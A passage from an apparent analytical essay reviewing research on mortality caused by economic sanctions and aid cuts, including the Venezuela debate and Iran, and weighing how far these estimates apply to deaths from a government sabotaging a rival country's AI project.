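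The researchers estimated these deaths rather than counting them. They took the death rate for each age group in each country and year, and tested whether it was higher while the country was under sanctions. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries, for worldwide changes such as better medicine, and for income, schooling, democracy and war. Under sanctions of any kind, the death rate of children under five was about 8.8 percent higher, enough to turn 50 deaths into 54. Among people aged 60 to 80, it was about 2.4 percent higher. The researchers reported these increases as 8.4 and 2.4 log points, which are hundredths of a unit on the natural-logarithm scale.

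They then applied the increase for each age group to the populations of the sanctioned countries. The total is high partly because so many people live under sanctions. It amounts to 3.6 percent of all deaths in those countries, so they had nearly 16 million deaths a year between them. The model includes only whether a country was under sanctions, not how harsh they were, so it applies the same percentage increase to a country whose generals can't get visas as to one that can hardly sell its oil.

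### Sanctions, or the crises that lead to them?

*Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2019) found that, across 98 developing countries, men's life expectancy was 14.7 years lower under UN sanctions than without sanctions. Sanctions probably did not cause the whole gap, because governments often impose them on countries that are at war or badly ruled, where people die younger anyway.

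Rodríguez and colleagues use four methods to separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of the crisis:

- Entropy balancing gives extra weight to unsanctioned countries that resemble the sanctioned ones, until the two groups match on average. It can't match them on anything the researchers haven't measured.
- An event study follows death rates before and after sanctions begin. There was no detectable difference in the three years beforehand. Under economic sanctions, infant mortality was then 5.9 log points higher in the first three years and 10.0 higher from the seventh year on.
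- Granger causality tests ask whether sanctions come before the deaths. Past and current sanctions predicted mortality, while future sanctions did not, which makes it less likely that rising mortality leads to sanctions. The test can mislead if people expect sanctions and react early.
- An instrumental variable is something that affects the chance of sanctions but has no other connection with deaths. The researchers use votes in the UN General Assembly.

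American and European governments seldom impose sanctions on countries that vote as they do at the United Nations, so the difference between a country's voting record and theirs helps predict unilateral sanctions. If UN votes do not affect infant deaths in any other way, any extra infant deaths associated with voting differently should be due to sanctions.

The voting method's weak point is that a government that votes against the United States might also run its economy badly. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but report that their main estimates mostly hold when they control for trade and macroeconomic policy. With the voting method, the estimated rise in under-five mortality is 26 log points, or 30 percent, for sanctions of any kind, which is three times the main estimate. For unilateral sanctions alone, the estimate is 23 log points, but it is so uncertain that the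 true effect could be zero. Sanctions may be unusually deadly in countries that have fallen out with the West, but the voting-based estimates may also reflect the effects of bad policies.

Non-economic sanctions, such as arms embargoes and travel bans, are associated with a rise of 8.4 log points in under-five mortality, slightly more than the 7.5 for economic sanctions. It is hard to see how a travel ban could cause this. Countries often face both kinds together, and when the model includes both, the estimates fall to 4.5 for non-economic sanctions and 5.2 for economic ones. Only the economic estimate is then clearly different from zero. The crisis may still account for some of the remaining association.

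The study gives good reason to think that sanctions have killed many people. The figure of 564,258 is much less certain, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a count, as people did with the figure of half a million dead children in Iraq. Rodríguez and colleagues also warn that governments' reasons for imposing sanctions have changed, so past effects may be a poor guide to future ones.

### What the estimates leave out

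The main estimates hold income constant. Suppose sanctions cut a country's income per person from 100 to 80. The model compares the country's death rate with the rate expected in an unsanctioned country with an income of 80, not 100. If some babies die because their parents became poorer, the model counts those deaths as an effect of low income, not of sanctions.

The remaining effect is the harm that sanctions do in other ways, such as by blocking medical supplies or hindering aid organizations. The 8.4 log points therefore can't be the effect of becoming 20 percent poorer. The full effect of sanctions might be larger, since it would include deaths from lost income, but simply adding those deaths isn't safe. In *Estimating causal effects of sanctions impacts* (Rodríguez, 2024), the same economist warns that controlling for something that sanctions influence can hide part of their effect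 or create a false correlation.

Sabotaging a rival's AI project would reduce its future income but, if the sabotage stayed narrow, would not disrupt its medical imports. The estimate mostly covers harms that such sabotage would avoid.

### UN sanctions, aid cuts and Iran

Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant effect of UN sanctions, but Gutmann and colleagues (2021) found that UN sanctions reduced life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years and American ones by 0.4 to 0.5. Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues note this conflict in *Beyond national resilience* (2025) and call for research that compares the two directly.

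The estimated effects of UN and unilateral sanctions are closer than they sound. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that UN sanctions change under-five mortality by 0.2 log points, plus or minus about 11. When their model includes both kinds of sanctions, the estimates are 8.0 for UN sanctions and 8.5 for unilateral ones, and only the unilateral estimate is statistically significant. The researchers say they can't rule out a substantial effect from UN sanctions.

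Gutmann and colleagues had only 64 country-years of UN sanctions in their data (a country-year is one country under sanctions for one year). Bad data from one or two countries could change their average considerably, and Iraq's false child mortality figures misled international agencies for about ten years. The study's model also includes the previous year's income, so it doesn't isolate the effect of lower income.

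They also looked at 100 country-years in which the UN or the United States threatened sanctions without imposing any, and found no significant fall in life expectancy. This supports their view that sanctions themselves lower life expectancy, rather than the troubles that provoke them. It also suggests that an economic threat causes few deaths if it is not carried out.

Cutting aid can cause deaths more directly. Gibson, Wise and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of aid sanctions on maternal and child mortality, 1990–2019*, studied 88 occasions on which governments or international organizations cut aid to punish a country. Aid for health fell by about 17 percent, infant mortality was 3.1 percent higher and maternal mortality was 6.4 percent higher. The estimated rise in under-five mortality was 3.6 percent, but that estimate is compatible with no effect. One of the researchers told the online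 magazine Think Global Health that mothers were hit hardest because community workers can give a sick child antibiotics, but a woman bleeding heavily in childbirth needs a skilled professional. This study, too, holds income per person constant.

Iran has been under some of the world's most extensive sanctions, yet its life expectancy trend did not clearly shift when the sanctions changed. *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (Majdzadeh, 2026) cites a 20-year study that found no clear effect on many major causes of death. The study did find that people repeatedly had trouble getting and affording medicine. Families and the health system may have absorbed some of the harm.

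Deaths can also rise sharply in a small group while barely changing the national average. According to a UN special rapporteur's report quoted by Think Global Health, deaths among Iranian patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, rose sixfold between 2018 and 2022. American authorities had fined a Swiss company $17 million for supplying the patients' medicine.

### The dispute over Venezuela

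Venezuela's economy shrank by almost three-quarters between 2013 and 2020. In August 2017, the United States barred Venezuela's government from borrowing on American markets, and in January 2019 it sanctioned the country's oil. Economists disagree sharply about how much of the collapse these measures caused.

Morales-Arilla, Santos and Partipilo Cornielles (2026), in *Identifying Economic and Migration Effects of US Sanctions*, compare Venezuela's oil-producing regions with the rest of the country. Economic activity didn't fall more in the oil regions than elsewhere, and migration didn't rise more, although those regions should have suffered most if sanctions had wrecked the economy by stopping oil sales. The economists also argue that the damage came too early to blame on sanctions. By the end of 2017, Venezuela had already suffered 52 percent of the loss in output and nearly all of the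 loss in imports that it would suffer by 2023, and undernourishment had risen from 2.5 to 23.5 percent of the population. They suggest, more tentatively, that sanctions helped by forcing the government to relax its controls on prices and foreign currency.

Rodríguez (2026) answered most of this in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse*, when the three economists published their main argument earlier in the year. He says the 52 percent counts 2017 as a year before sanctions, although they began that August. If the earlier period ends in 2016, the share is 35.6 percent. The economy shrank by an average of 6.7 percent a year from 2013 to 2016 and 23.5 percent a year from 2017 to 2020. His opponents concluded from a straight line on a graph that the decline hadn't accelerated, but a straight line downward means that the percentage loss grows each year. An economy that goes from 100 to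 80 to 60 to 40 loses 20 percent, then 25, then 33.

Oil prices further complicate the comparison. The price of Venezuelan oil fell by 66 percent between 2012 and 2016, then began to recover just as the sanctions started. He argues that the economy should have improved as well, so something else must have been holding it back. He also rejects the regional comparison, because a country that earns less foreign currency has to cut imports and public spending everywhere.

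Santos and his co-authors replied that the economy did better under sanctions than its earlier trend predicted. They projected that trend by extending the decline in growth from 1.3 percent in 2013 to minus 17 percent in 2016. *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis* (Rodríguez, 2026) calculates that this trend implies a 98 percent collapse by 2023, leaving income per person at $107, less than half that of Burundi, the world's poorest country.

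He is right that this projection is unbelievable. But the economy shrank by 17 percent in 2016, before any of these sanctions. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, it would have lost 53 percent of its output between 2016 and 2020, compared with the 66 percent it actually lost. On that crude assumption, the earlier crisis accounts for most of the collapse and the sanctions for some of it. Without the sanctions, though, rising oil prices would probably have slowed the decline, which would make the sanctions' share larger.

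None of this shows how many people died. In 2019 Jeffrey Sachs and Mark Weisbrot claimed that the 2017 sanctions had led to 40,000 deaths. Infant mortality rose by 40 to 70 percent between 2013 and 2017, depending on the source, so most of the rise came before the sanctions. Santos and his co-authors say the mortality rate levelled off in 2017 and 2018. Rodríguez replies that one of their two data series is flat only because the government stopped reporting deaths, and that the other rises steeply in those years.

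### Income and infant deaths

The sanctions studies don't isolate the effect of income, but research that Gutmann and colleagues cite looks at it directly and finds that infant mortality in developing countries rises when national income suddenly falls. The effect is larger in poorer countries and when income falls more. It is also twice as large for girls as for boys, perhaps because families protect their sons first.

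Slower growth is less severe, but it could still cause deaths. Suppose each 1 percent of extra income lowers infant mortality by 0.2 to 0.4 percent. Economists often associate this range with Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers's 1996 article on developing countries, *Wealthier is Healthier*. The range is only an assumption here, and the true figure for any particular country could be quite different.

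In the earlier example, 20 years of growth at 3 percent instead of 5 left a country's income at 0.68 of what it could have been. Infant deaths would therefore be roughly 8 percent higher than on the faster path at the low end of the range ((1/0.68)^0.2 = 1.08) and 17 percent higher at the high end ((1/0.68)^0.4 = 1.17).

Suppose 10,000 infants would die in the twentieth year on the faster path. The table assumes that the number of births stays the same and that only income affects mortality.

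| Fall in infant mortality per 1% of extra income | Infant deaths in a year now | In year 20 at 5% growth | In year 20 at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12,200 | 10,000 | 10,800 |
| 0.4% | 14,800 | 10,000 | 11,700 |

Infant deaths fall in every case, so a survey would find no rise in mortality like the one researchers looked for in Iraq. But 800 to 1,700 more infants would die in the twentieth year than if the economy had grown faster. Over the whole 20 years, the additional deaths would total about 9,000 to 19,000.

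Venezuela and Iraq show how unreliable such a formula can be. Venezuela's output had fallen by 37 percent by 2017, which should have raised infant mortality by 10 to 20 percent, but it rose by 40 to 70 percent. Iraq's estimated 87 percent fall in income should have raised infant mortality by at least half, far more than the later surveys suggest. Iraq distributed food rations, while Venezuela had severe food shortages. What a government does for its poorest people seems to matter at least as much as how much income the country loses.

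### How far this applies to lost AI growth

A sudden contraction is more dangerous than slower growth, even if both leave a country with the same income. When an economy shrinks by a fifth, workers lose their jobs, tax revenue falls and clinics run out of supplies within months. If growth instead slows from 5 percent to 3, existing clinics stay supplied, new ones open a few years later than planned, and families and officials have more time to adjust. We can therefore infer little from Venezuela about a country that loses an AI project and continues to grow. The comparison would become relevant if the sabotage caused a financial crash, or if the government had borrowed heavily against growth that never came.

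The way people lose access to treatment also differs. Think Global Health quotes a Syrian health official who told the Sunday Times that his ministry had spent two months trying to buy a dialysis machine for a children's hospital in Damascus. It had a supplier and a contract but couldn't make the payment. The machine already existed, and children needed it that week. Sabotaging an AI project wouldn't normally stop a hospital from buying one, though it might if the sabotage also disrupted the banks or the power supply.

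Wealth makes a large difference too. If infant mortality is 50 per 1,000 births in a poor country and 5 in a rich one, an 8 percent increase would mean 4,000 extra deaths per million births in the poor country and 400 in the rich one. The percentage might also be smaller in the rich country, where most babies already get good care. Gutmann and colleagues found that American sanctions significantly reduced life expectancy only in countries with a worse than average record on democracy, human rights and conflict. The United States can afford to protect its poor from the loss of an AI project, and China probably can as well. But the lost growth might also have benefited their poorer trading partners, which would have fewer resources to absorb the loss.

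The most serious loss might be medical. If an AI project would have led to a drug that saves 50,000 lives a year, delaying the drug by two years would result in 100,000 deaths. Many of these deaths would occur outside the rival country, and some would be among the saboteur's own citizens. But nobody can identify such a drug in advance. The project might have produced nothing useful for medicine, or another laboratory might have found the drug at about the same time. If the project had a 10 percent chance of bringing the drug forward by two years, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives.

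The studies of sanctions and aid can't supply these probabilities, because they measure what happens when patients lose existing treatment. A government planning sabotage would have to make its own estimate. It would be wrong to assume zero just because the estimate is uncertain, or to apply Venezuela's death rates to a country whose economy was only growing more slowly.
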